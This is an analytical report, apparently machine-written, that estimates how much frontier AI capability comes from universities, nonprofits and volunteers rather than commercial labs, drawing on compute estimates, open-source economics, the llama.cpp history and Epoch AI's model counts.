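# How much frontier AI capability can come from actors outside commercial labs

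## What counts as outside a commercial lab, and what counts as frontier capability?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and answer questions on many subjects, whose capability is at or near the highest available at the time. Most frontier models come from companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI in China. Universities, nonprofits, governments, volunteer communities and individuals also build models, and companies use methods, data and software that these outsiders have published. Any estimate of how much outsiders contribute to AI progress depends on who counts as an outsider and what one measures.

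### How developers build a model and measure its size

Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm keeps adjusting its parameters, or weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units inside it act on one another. Post-training improves the resulting "base model" with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Engineers then add scaffolding, software around the model that lets it browse the web, keep notes or carry out a plan.

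According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pretraining takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. But different developers sometimes handle different stages, and recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used. A group that cannot pay for pretraining can still contribute at these later stages.

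Compute is the computing power that goes into training, testing or running AI. Analysts count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, uses two methods to estimate it. For an ordinary network, the formula in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* is:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

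The 2 stands for a multiplication and an addition at each connection. The 3 covers one round of work to make a prediction and roughly two more to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion connections that reads 10 trillion word fragments once takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other method multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reach in practice. A hundred thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fifty times as much as in the first example.

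FLOP measure the amount of computation done. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures the size of a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Developers don't always own the fleets they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies.

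### When a model is at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten for training compute when it came out. This definition is easy to apply, but two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do. Moonshot made its October 2026 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving an existing model, Kimi K3, much more post-training. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On that evidence it belonged at the frontier, whatever its rank in training compute.

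A model has a firm claim to frontier capability only if it scores well on several tests, including some that its developer could not prepare for, because developers can tune a model towards a public test much more easily than towards a private one. When Amazon (2026) launched its own model, Ergo, it also ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on two sets of programming tasks. On DeepSWE, a public test, Kimi solved 77.9% and Opus 71.3%. On private tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, Kimi solved 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Amazon is not a neutral judge, since it competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and has invested heavily in Opus's developer, Anthropic.

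### Who is outside

A commercial lab is a company that develops AI models for profit, whether or not it publishes them. A non-commercial actor develops AI, but not mainly to sell it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models, and these include most kinds of non-commercial actor. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, makes the OLMo models. The National Library of Norway runs an AI lab, which makes it a government developer. Masakhane, a grassroots network, adapts models to African languages. Universities also build models, such as Apertus, made by ETH Zurich and EPFL in Switzerland, and some people post models as private individuals.

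Models are usually sorted by their authors' employers. Under Epoch's rule, described in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), a model counts as "Industry" if its authors work for private companies, as "Academia" if they work for universities, and as a collaboration if at least 30% come from each group. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current models, counts as industry under this rule. Only one of its eight authors (12.5%) gave a university address, in Toronto, and he had done the work while at Google.

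In the estimates that follow, whether work counts as outside a commercial lab depends on who directed it and for what purpose. Large gifts of money or equipment are listed separately. Counting authors would not show who paid for the chips or who sells the result, and the hard cases depend on those facts.

Cloud companies give academics free computing time, often on condition that they publish. If a university team trains a model on chips a company has donated, the model is non-commercial, because the team picks the project and has nothing to sell. But the chips are still a commercial input, and the company can withdraw them.

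When a professor also holds a company post, the affiliation listed on a paper doesn't reliably show which institution produced the work. The work counts as coming from the institution whose staff time and machines produced it. If both institutions supplied a substantial part, or nobody can tell which one did, the work counts as joint. Joint work has its own column, so the outsiders' share is a range from their share without joint work to their share with it.

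OpenAI, the best-known company controlled by a nonprofit, counts as a commercial lab because it develops models and sells access to them, regardless of who appoints its board. If its parent foundation pays a university for research, that research is non-commercial work funded with commercial money. The startup Cohere had the reverse arrangement, with a nonprofit arm that produced the Aya models from Cohere's Command models and invited volunteers to contribute language data. Those models count as commercial, and the volunteers' data counts as non-commercial.

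The hardest case to classify is probably BigScience, a project coordinated by the startup Hugging Face that built the language model BLOOM. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations took part, according to Linåker and colleagues, and the model was trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a government subsidy. This report counts BLOOM as non-commercial because it relied so heavily on volunteers and public compute and was not Hugging Face's product. But the volunteers might have produced nothing without a company to organise them, so the report counts the coordination as a commercial input, like the donated chips.

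### Why "open" does not mean "non-commercial"

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source software, has an AI standard that falls between the two. It requires weights and code but accepts sufficiently detailed information about the training data in place of the data itself.

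The difference matters for research. Two researchers found that certain rare strings of text made language models fail in odd but repeatable ways, and traced the failures partly to word fragments that rarely appeared in the training data. That explanation is much easier to check on a model whose training data is public, and an Ai2 developer told Linåker and colleagues that the finding had helped the institute improve its own models. Some companies are this open too. Hugging Face has published large datasets and training software alongside its small SmolLM models.

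Most leading open-weight models are commercial products, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example from China. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model for the company's apps and its API, a paid connection for other people's software, with the weights to follow. Moonshot released the weights about two weeks after the paid launch, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users will pay somebody to run it. Moonshot has also tried to keep some control over that business. The licence for the earlier Kimi K3, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

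Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, is an American example with a different business model. Customers can download the weights and run them on their own machines, or rent the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) describes a faster version in preview on Amazon's own chips. The free model gives people a reason to become customers for Amazon's paid services. Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", a term that covers only the weights, whereas a fully open model also includes open data and code.

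Both models therefore count as company work in an estimate of the outsiders' share. Counting every downloadable model as the work of "the community" would credit volunteers with some of the most expensive projects in the industry.

### Four things a share can measure

People who disagree about how much outsiders contribute are often counting different things. At least four are worth keeping apart:

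- leading models built: the fraction of frontier models that non-commercial actors trained;
- ideas used inside leading models: the fraction of the important methods in those models that outsiders found, whoever trained the model;
- shared inputs: the fraction of the datasets, software and benchmarks (standard tests) in common use that outsiders made or maintain;
- improvements to released models: the capability that outsiders add to a model after its developer has published it.

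How much credit actors outside commercial labs get for the transformer depends on the measure. Google trained the first transformers, and companies train nearly all of those now at the frontier, so outsiders get almost no credit if we count models built.

Whether an idea came from outside a commercial lab depends on how finely one divides the credit. The core of the transformer, for example, is its attention mechanism, which lets the model give more weight to the parts of a text that matter most for interpreting a given word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at universities in Bremen and Montreal, introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. Google's researchers then showed that a network could rely on attention and drop the older machinery that read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer is Google's if it counts as one invention, but universities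 have a claim to the first step if it counts as two.

Outsiders contribute substantially to the inputs that AI developers share. The Google team demonstrated its design on translation tests from an annual workshop run mainly by university researchers, and the training text included proceedings of the European Parliament. Developers still draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and on The Pile, a dataset from the volunteer community EleutherAI. Meta led the development of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to write their models, before handing it to the nonprofit Linux Foundation, so its classification depends on whether one considers who developed it or who maintains it now.

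Outsiders also adapt models that companies have released. The SpeakLeash Foundation in Poland built its Polish-language Bielik models on one from the French company Mistral, and AI Singapore adapted models from Meta and Google to Southeast Asian languages. Speakers of those languages benefit, but the gains would not show up in a ranking of the best general-purpose models. One contribution can also count twice. BAAI, a nonprofit institute in Beijing, published a post-training dataset that it says other developers used on more than 130 models within three months. The dataset is a shared input, and each model it improved also counts as an improvement to a released model. Adding or averaging the four shares would give a meaningless number.

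### The share so far and the share that could come

All four measures describe the past share, meaning how much outsiders contributed while companies worked alongside them. Predicting what would happen if commercial labs stopped requires a different quantity, the potential share, which is how much of the same progress outsiders would deliver on their own over a given period.

The past share and the potential share can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose frontier models gained from 100 equally useful methods over ten years, and outsiders found 20 of them. The past share is 20%. Suppose also that 5 of those 20 required experiments on chips donated by companies, and that universities would have found 30 of the companies' 80 methods on their own within the same ten years. The potential share is then 20 − 5 + 30 out of 100, or 45%. If instead 15 of the 20 required company chips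 and universities would have found only 5 of the companies' methods, the potential share is 10%. The past share is 20% in both cases, so estimating the potential share also requires knowing how much outsiders depend on companies and how much of the companies' work others would have repeated.

A gap could open in either direction. Researchers who leave companies could take their skills to universities, and funders might follow them. But outsiders would lose donated computing time and the supply of new models to build on. They would keep the models already released, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. They could also keep using distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". But distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it cannot directly advance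 the state of the art. It could spread the abilities of the last company models to many others, but going further would take new methods or new large training runs.

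## What does the economics of open source predict about AI?

Around 2000, economists and legal scholars tried to explain how unpaid programmers were writing software that competed with the products of the largest companies. The best-known examples were Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991, and Apache, a program that delivers web pages. Both are open source, meaning that anyone may read, change and share the code. The researchers proposed fairly exact conditions under which people can produce something together without a company directing them. Checking each stage of AI development against those conditions gives a first prediction of where outsiders could do the work of commercial labs.

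### Benkler's third way of organising work

The most influential of these theories starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work from one another at market prices. He answered that using markets has costs, because buyers and sellers must define what they are trading, agree a contract and enforce it. Inside a firm, a manager's instructions replace many of these contracts. But managing people also has costs, which rise as the firm grows, so a firm stops growing when a smaller one could do the next piece of work more cheaply.

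The legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that free software fitted neither the market nor the firm. Some contributors had employers, and some hoped to sell their services later, but in most cases they chose which project to join and which part of it to write without following a boss's orders or market prices. He called this third arrangement peer production and, applying Coase's own test, argued that people will organise work this way when it costs less than using a market or a firm.

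Open-source production can cost less partly because people usually know better than any manager what they are good at and what they feel like doing at a given moment. A job title or a salary conveys little of this information. People also misjudge themselves, so nearly every successful project has some form of peer review.

The other part is the range of possible matches between people and tasks. Suppose two firms each have 10 programmers and 10 tasks. Each firm can choose among 100 pairings of a person with a task, or 200 in total. If all 20 programmers can work on all 20 tasks, there are 400 pairings, and some of the new ones will probably be better than any that either firm could make alone.

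Benkler's explanation of why people take part depends on the size of the contributions. Some are too small to be worth buying, yet still worth having, when:

cost of arranging payment > value of the contribution > cost of arranging social rewards

Suppose a correction to a program is worth $5, but agreeing on a price and paying for it would cost $20. No firm would buy it. A website that accepts corrections and thanks contributors costs 50 cents per correction, so it can get this one if the contributor's enjoyment and standing among peers outweigh that 50 cents. Offering money can even discourage people, just as, in Benkler's example, a dinner guest who offers to pay the hosts after the meal probably won't be invited back.

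The theory gives four conditions that matter for AI:

- modular work: people can produce the parts independently and at different times;
- small tasks: most parts need little time or effort, although a project gains from having some larger ones for its keenest members;
- cheap integration: the project can reject bad contributions and join the good ones together at low cost;
- cheap and widespread equipment: participants already have the machines they need.

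The equipment condition matters most for frontier models, and its wording is narrower than people sometimes assume. Benkler wrote of settings where the costs of physical capital "for fixation and communication are low and widely distributed". Fixation means recording something in a form others can store and use. In 2002, a programmer or writer could do nearly all of this with a desktop computer and an internet connection.

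Elsewhere in the article, Benkler argued that the total cost or complexity of a project does not limit peer production. That holds when a project mainly needs people's time, since thirty thousand people can do a thirty-thousand-hour job in an hour each. A machine that somebody must buy before anyone can start is a different kind of cost. Benkler did not expect peer production to replace firms, and he confined his claims to information and culture.

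### When people can lend their equipment

*Sharing Nicely* (Benkler, 2004) extended the theory from people's time to the spare capacity of things they own. Benkler called personal computers "lumpy" goods because people can't buy only the processing they need, so most owners have more capacity than they use. He also called them "mid-grained", meaning that many people own one and the machines are regularly idle. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, ran on the spare capacity of more than four million volunteers' computers.

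A project like that may use an enormous amount of equipment in total, but Benkler thought it mattered more how widely people owned it, because each volunteer had already bought a computer for other reasons. He did not expect widespread decentralised sharing where useful work required a large upfront investment, as in making cars or steel. Communities sometimes build irrigation systems and dams together, but they tend to adopt quotas, formal policing and other practices of firms and governments. The BLOOM project similarly relied on a company to coordinate the volunteers and a public supercomputer to train the model.

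Whether something is mid-grained depends on how wealthy its potential owners are. Benkler noted that a personal computer was mid-grained in the United States but not in Bangladesh. By the same reasoning, a graphics card for video games is mid-grained among hobbyists in rich countries, while a cluster of ten thousand data-centre chips is too expensive for individuals anywhere.

### Why people contribute and why companies pay

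In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why thousands of excellent programmers would give their work away when many of the people who gained from it were well off or ran large corporations. Altruism seemed an incomplete answer, since it had not played a major role in other industries. They drew on research about "career concerns", the idea that people work partly to influence future employers. Open source code is public and often carries its author's name, so it can show strangers what the author can do.

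That motive may work against outsiders in AI. If people contribute partly to attract employers, companies are most likely to hire the best contributors. Losing a few of them can matter a great deal, because a project with hundreds of contributors may depend on a dozen. Lerner and Tirole reported an analysis of 25 million lines of code from 3,149 projects, with nearly 13,000 contributors. More than three quarters of the contributors had contributed only once, and the most productive tenth had written 72% of the code.

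Many contributors also want the software for themselves. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation by users, found that people who work with scientific instruments often improve them. Lerner and Tirole point out that one user's fix for a particular problem can become a solution for many others. In AI, for example, the National Library of Norway's AI lab needed some of Hugging Face's code to run on JAX, a different software system from the one Hugging Face had used. According to Linåker and colleagues, the library worked with Hugging Face to convert the code, and other developers could then use the converted version. Users like this don't need to be paid to share their improvements, because they would have made them anyway.

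Companies have their own reasons to pay for open source software. They can split the cost of software they all need, influence technical standards and find people to recruit. They can also give away one product to raise demand for another. A chip company, for example, gains when free software runs well on its chips. Sharing can also improve a company's own research. Lerner and Tirole cite studies in which drug companies that encouraged their scientists to do basic research got more out of their research spending, apparently because they recognised promising discoveries sooner and attracted better scientists. But these motives give companies much more reason to share what supports their main product than to share the product itself.

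### Which stages of AI development fit the conditions

The table applies Benkler's conditions to the main stages of building and using a model. The middle column gives a judgement about how much of each stage outsiders could do if they had to organise and equip themselves.

| Stage | Room for outsiders | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Large | People can write, translate or label examples separately, and others can check them. Copyright and the expense of cleaning huge collections set limits. |
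| Training software | Medium | Programmers can work on separate parts, but few have the expertise, and some faults appear only on large clusters. |
| Architecture ideas | Medium | An idea needs little equipment and anyone can reuse it. Testing it at full size can need a great deal. |
| Pretraining | Small | Each step depends on earlier ones, and a frontier run needs a very large block of computing power. |
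| Post-training | Medium | People can prepare examples separately, and small runs are affordable. Large runs are not, and companies keep many methods secret. |
| Evaluation | Large | Test questions are separate and small, and experts in many fields can write them. Running long tests on large models costs more. |
| Tools around models | Large | The code divides into parts, and contributors can often write and test it on their own computers. |

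Data collection resembles the projects that first interested Benkler. Tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars for NASA, some for only five minutes at a time. Volunteers on the website Distributed Proofreaders checked the digital text of books against scanned pages, correcting one page or as many as they liked. AI projects similarly have native speakers check text in languages with few digital sources. But Linåker and colleagues also heard that cleaning data gets less attention than training models. Some organisations were unwilling to share a collection after spending so much time on it.

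Training software is mainly short of people who can work on it. EleutherAI, a volunteer community, publishes GPT-NeoX, a program for training large models. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that outside contributions were rare because of the expertise they required. Much pretraining software also depends on the developers' own internal tools, so it would be little use to other organisations. Reporting a fault is easier than rewriting the program. Ai2, the American research institute, found a fault in how the widely used PyTorch software shuffled numbers and reported it to the PyTorch team.

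Ideas for new model designs fit the theory better. Benkler regarded academic science as the most important example of peer production, because researchers choose their own projects and publish results for anyone to extend. A new design costs nothing to copy. But researchers may need an expensive test to find out how useful an idea is at the frontier, and then they have the same problem as anyone who wants to pretrain a model.

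Pretraining fails nearly all the conditions. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Thousands of chips can process different pieces of text at once, but they have to keep combining their corrections to the weights, so volunteers can't each train a separate part of the model and join the parts at the end. Quality control is also harder, because a bad correction during training can affect everything the model does, whereas an error in an encyclopedia article stays in that article.

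The cost is just as hard to divide. If a frontier run costs $300 million, a group with $3 million can train a much smaller model, but it can't train one hundredth of the frontier model and leave the rest to 99 other groups. Better software for linking distant computers might make it easier for groups to combine their work, but someone would still have to provide enough suitable chips. The developers Linåker and colleagues interviewed mostly dealt with this by finding a large partner. The Polish SpeakLeash Foundation, for example, trained its Bielik models at the Cyfronet supercomputing centre. Such centres benefit because a large training run shows how well their machines handle heavy workloads. An internal team at SpeakLeash still did most of the training, partly because so few people in Poland had the necessary expertise.

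Theory and current practice differ most in post-training. Much of the work can be divided, since one group can write mathematical problems while another collects examples of good programming. Yet Linåker and colleagues found relatively little open collaboration at this stage, because developers wanted to protect their methods and were changing their models too quickly to coordinate with outsiders. Hugging Face did send an unfinished version of its small SmolLM model to some startups for comments, but this was a selected group, and the startups were companies themselves. Secrecy has reduced the share of the work outsiders have done more than the share they could do, since a university can start its own post-training project without a company's permission, though it may have to rediscover what the company already knows.

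In the same study, evaluation was the most collaborative part of post-training. A developer at BAAI, the nonprofit institute in Beijing, said the institute could not create every benchmark it needed, so it used many that others had published. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness helps with integration by running different benchmarks in a consistent way, so developers can compare their models.

Across the 14 projects, collaboration was narrow before a model's release and much broader afterwards. This agrees with most of the table, but Linåker and colleagues did not choose projects at random. They began with the 250 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that met their criteria, found no community-driven projects in their first selection, and added some they already knew about. They also sought out projects that collaborated. Their interviews are good evidence of what kinds of collaboration are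 possible, but not of what share of all AI work outsiders do.

### What happened to llama.cpp

Tools for running models should be among the easiest things for outsiders to build, so the history of llama.cpp is a fairly demanding test of the theory. The programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, an open source program, in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on people's own computers. Meta's software was written for computers with an Nvidia graphics chip, but llama.cpp worked on an ordinary processor and could store each weight in only 4 bits. At that size, seven billion weights take up about 3.5 gigabytes, rather than 14 gigabytes at the more usual 16 bits, and fit in a laptop's memory.

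*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed 7,681 contributions that the project had accepted by March 2026. It separated core team members from other contributors, whom it grouped by the employer that their email address or public profile suggested. Individuals made about 65% of contributions in the project's first quarters but about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took a growing share.

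The fall is large, but individuals could have made as many contributions as before, or even more, while those from companies and the core team grew faster. A count of contributions also gives a spelling correction the same weight as a major new feature. The contributors' employers are somewhat uncertain too, because people change jobs and leave their profiles incomplete.

The companies that contributed to llama.cpp had clear reasons to do so. By March 2026 the project had separate code for 17 kinds of hardware, which let chip makers adapt it to their own products. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads, for instance, added short pieces of code that let their chips use work already done for Nvidia's. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a minority of the code for Nvidia chips, and the leading individual contributor to that code was a researcher from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology acting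 in a personal capacity. But Nvidia went from almost no contributions to about half of the project's work on Vulkan, a system meant to work across different makers' chips, by 2026. Some of what it added works only on Nvidia hardware.

Model developers contributed far less. For the 69 model families with at least five contributions each, Lee and colleagues found that the median number from the model's own developer was zero. Core team members made 34.4% of these contributions, and people with no known affiliation made 30.2%. So volunteers and a small maintenance team made companies' models more useful, usually with little help from the companies that released them.

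By then the core team had its own company, ggml.ai, which Gerganov had founded in June 2023 with money from two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. In February 2026 he and the team, who maintain the program, became full-time employees of Hugging Face, which also runs the main website from which users download models. The code kept its MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell it. Even so, Lee and colleagues argue that employing the maintainers and running the site gives Hugging Face influence over which models people find and how easily they can run them. Their evidence shows a growing dependence on Hugging Face's file conversions and default download options, but it does not include a case in which the company used its position to keep out a competitor.

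Benkler's theory can account for much of this. He expected some projects to bring back a hierarchy or a market, but only for integration, because someone has to check contributions and combine them. That job grew as llama.cpp came to support more than 100 model families, and initial funding was not a permanent way to pay for it. The theory was right about how a project like this could begin and grow, but it gives less reason to think that volunteers will keep doing most of the work once companies depend on it.

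### How far the comparison with Linux holds

Linux also attracted companies, and it stayed open. Developers paid by their employers now write most of the changes to its kernel, the central part of the operating system. If that has not harmed Linux, the changes at llama.cpp may be a sign of success.

In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, a survey of the field, Benkler argues that companies can join a project without ending peer production as long as ownership does not decide who may do what. IBM, for example, contributed to Apache without owning or hosting the project. Apache still had 55% of the market for web server software in January 2013, compared with Microsoft's 17%. Benkler also cites Wikitravel, a travel guide that volunteers wrote on a company's website. When the volunteers came to dislike the company's policies, they copied the text, as its licence allowed, and started Wikivoyage.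 Dissatisfied contributors to llama.cpp could likewise copy its code and start a new project.

Such a threat is only credible if the people who leave can maintain the copy. Many rival companies pay for work on Linux, so the kernel could survive the loss of any one of them, but the core team of llama.cpp works for a single employer. That employer does have reasons to remain neutral. Its investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and it reportedly refused a further $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor. Linux's licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes on the same terms, while the MIT licence lets a company keep its changes to llama.cpp private.

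Linux shows that company money and open code can go together, so even a perfect match between Linux and open-source AI would not show that outsiders could manage without the money. Some of that money would probably continue if commercial labs stopped building models, since chip makers would still want existing models to run well on their products. But they would have less reason to pay once there were few new models to support.

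The comparison is weakest for frontier models themselves. Rival companies can share Linux because most of them make their money from something else, and each can contribute by assigning a few programmers. Each accepted change also carries over into later versions. Further post-training can improve a model in a similar way, but a new pretraining run costs another very large sum. To pretrain a frontier model the way companies maintain Linux, competing labs would have to pool hundreds of millions of dollars and then give away a model that each of them could have sold.

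## How many leading models come from outside companies?

Most counts of who builds important AI systems start from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* sorted the 95 notable models of 2025 by type of developer. Companies built 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities built 5 together, universities built 1 alone, and 2 were listed as "other", which probably covers nonprofits and volunteer projects. If it does, outsiders built 3 of the 95 on their own (3.2%), or 8 including the joint models (8.4%).

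Counting models by organisation instead of by sector shows more university involvement, usually alongside a company. OpenAI has the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 4, the University of Illinois has 3, and Ai2 has 1. Only one model on the list counted as purely academic, so at least three of Tsinghua's four had partners outside academia.

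### How companies took over

Universities still released most of the significant machine-learning models in 2014, according to Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023). The investment firm BOND divides the record into an academic era from 2003 to 2014 and an industry era since. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that companies produced 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024.

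Companies came to dominate earlier if only the largest models are counted. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Universities apparently kept making notable models for a while after they stopped making very large ones. Companies' presence in published research grew much more slowly. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

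The one-year jump from 60% to nearly 90% probably overstates the real change. Academic work often takes years to win recognition, so counts for a recent year tend to show a larger commercial share than they will later. The 2025 count used a copy of the data from February 12, 2026, only six weeks after the year ended.

This problem is worse for the 2026 figures. Our World in Data last updated its version on November 26, 2026, and marks that year as incomplete. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the rules for the list, says the most prominent releases are usually added within days, while less prominent models can take months. A calculation made before the year's end would therefore overstate the companies' share.

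### What gets a model onto the list

A model counts as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest;
- comparable historical significance;
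- a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model is at least as notable as the others.

The cost test favours companies, and the advantage grows as they spend more. If the most expensive model so far cost $400 million, a new model must cost at least $4 million to qualify on cost alone. A $2 million university model would have qualified when the record was $150 million, but not at $400 million. A company's model can also pass this test even if it is mediocre. The test for monthly users favours companies too, since few universities run a chatbot for the public.

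Counting citations ought to favour universities, because academics publish their methods and cite each other. But hardly any paper collects 5,000 citations within a year, so few recent models can qualify this way. The threshold also used to be lower. Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) gives it as 1,000 citations, and says models from 2020 onwards were selected subjectively because their importance was harder to assess.

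That leaves the performance test, which requires no money or users, as the main way for a new outside model to qualify. Developers normally have to show the best result on a recognised benchmark, such as one with at least 100 citations, but Epoch AI's staff accept other convincing evidence. Whether a model is included then depends heavily on how closely the staff follow its field. By June 2026 the wider database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards. Universities do some of their best work in more specialised fields, where Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage is probably worse.

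So the list is a curated selection, not intended as a census, but the bias would have to be very large to change the general result. If all five joint models are counted as outside models, outsiders account for 8 of the 95. For that share to reach a quarter, Epoch's staff would have to have missed 21 notable outside models in 2025 and none from companies. They may well have missed several, but 21 seems unlikely.

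### The largest general models outside companies

Epoch's category of frontier models is narrower, covering only the top ten by training compute, so it is even harder for outsiders to qualify. The table lists estimated training compute for some of the main non-commercial general models. For a single pass through the data, Epoch's formula reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

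| Model | Developer | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (November 2025) | Ai2 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Stanford and Open Athena | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (October 2026) | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin Snowball (October 2026) | Open Athena | 2 billion of 67 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
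| Marin 535B (pretraining ended November 2026) | Open Athena | 23 billion of 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In the large Marin model, each token goes to 8 of 384 experts and to 2 shared experts that process every token (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Only the parameters used for a token count towards compute, so a model with 535 billion parameters can need much less computation than Apertus, which has 70 billion.

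Hardware records give a rough check on the figure for Olmo. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam et al., 2026) reports that Ai2 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to get from the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula gives a little over half as much, which is reasonable because the 56 days also included post-training and tests.

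Apertus used the most compute of the five but was still far from the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, and used five times as much compute as Apertus. The earlier example of a frontier-scale run, on a hundred thousand chips for 90 days, would use about forty times as much as Apertus. Companies now disclose so little that estimates for their newest models can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but only a larger error would put any of these five near the top ten. Outsiders' share of frontier models is therefore currently zero by Epoch's definition.

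Marin is the project that aims most directly at the frontier. It began at Stanford in 2024 and now belongs mainly to Open Athena, a nonprofit that gives academic researchers access to resources normally found in industry. A year after the move, its staff had grown from one full-time employee to ten, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The training run for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used 792 Nvidia chips in eleven racks. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the compute to a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model still counts as non-commercial because Open Athena chose and ran the project.

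Better methods let Marin get more from its chips. It trained the Delphi models, a series of increasing size, with up to 10²³ FLOP and used them to forecast the results of runs 300 times larger to within 0.2%. This let it plan a large run without first paying for several failed ones. A later mixture-of-experts model took 6.7 times less computation than the older recipe would have needed for the same result, though the practical saving on Marin's chips was 3.6 times. Companies also build mixture-of-experts models, so the saving doesn't by itself bring Marin closer to them.

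### How far behind they are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on openness as well as capability, and non-commercial models lead its *Openness Index*. Two Olmo models and Apertus 70B share the top score of 89 out of 100, while some of OpenAI's models get 6. On capability, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that fully open models still trail other open-weight models. However, the team's smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including the open-weight ones. The Apertus developers also have aims that a company might not put first, such as covering more than 1,000 languages, training only on openly available data, and removing the pages of websites that have since opted out.

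One way to measure the gap is to find the earliest leading model that an outside model matches and count the months between the two releases. The result depends heavily on which tests define a match.

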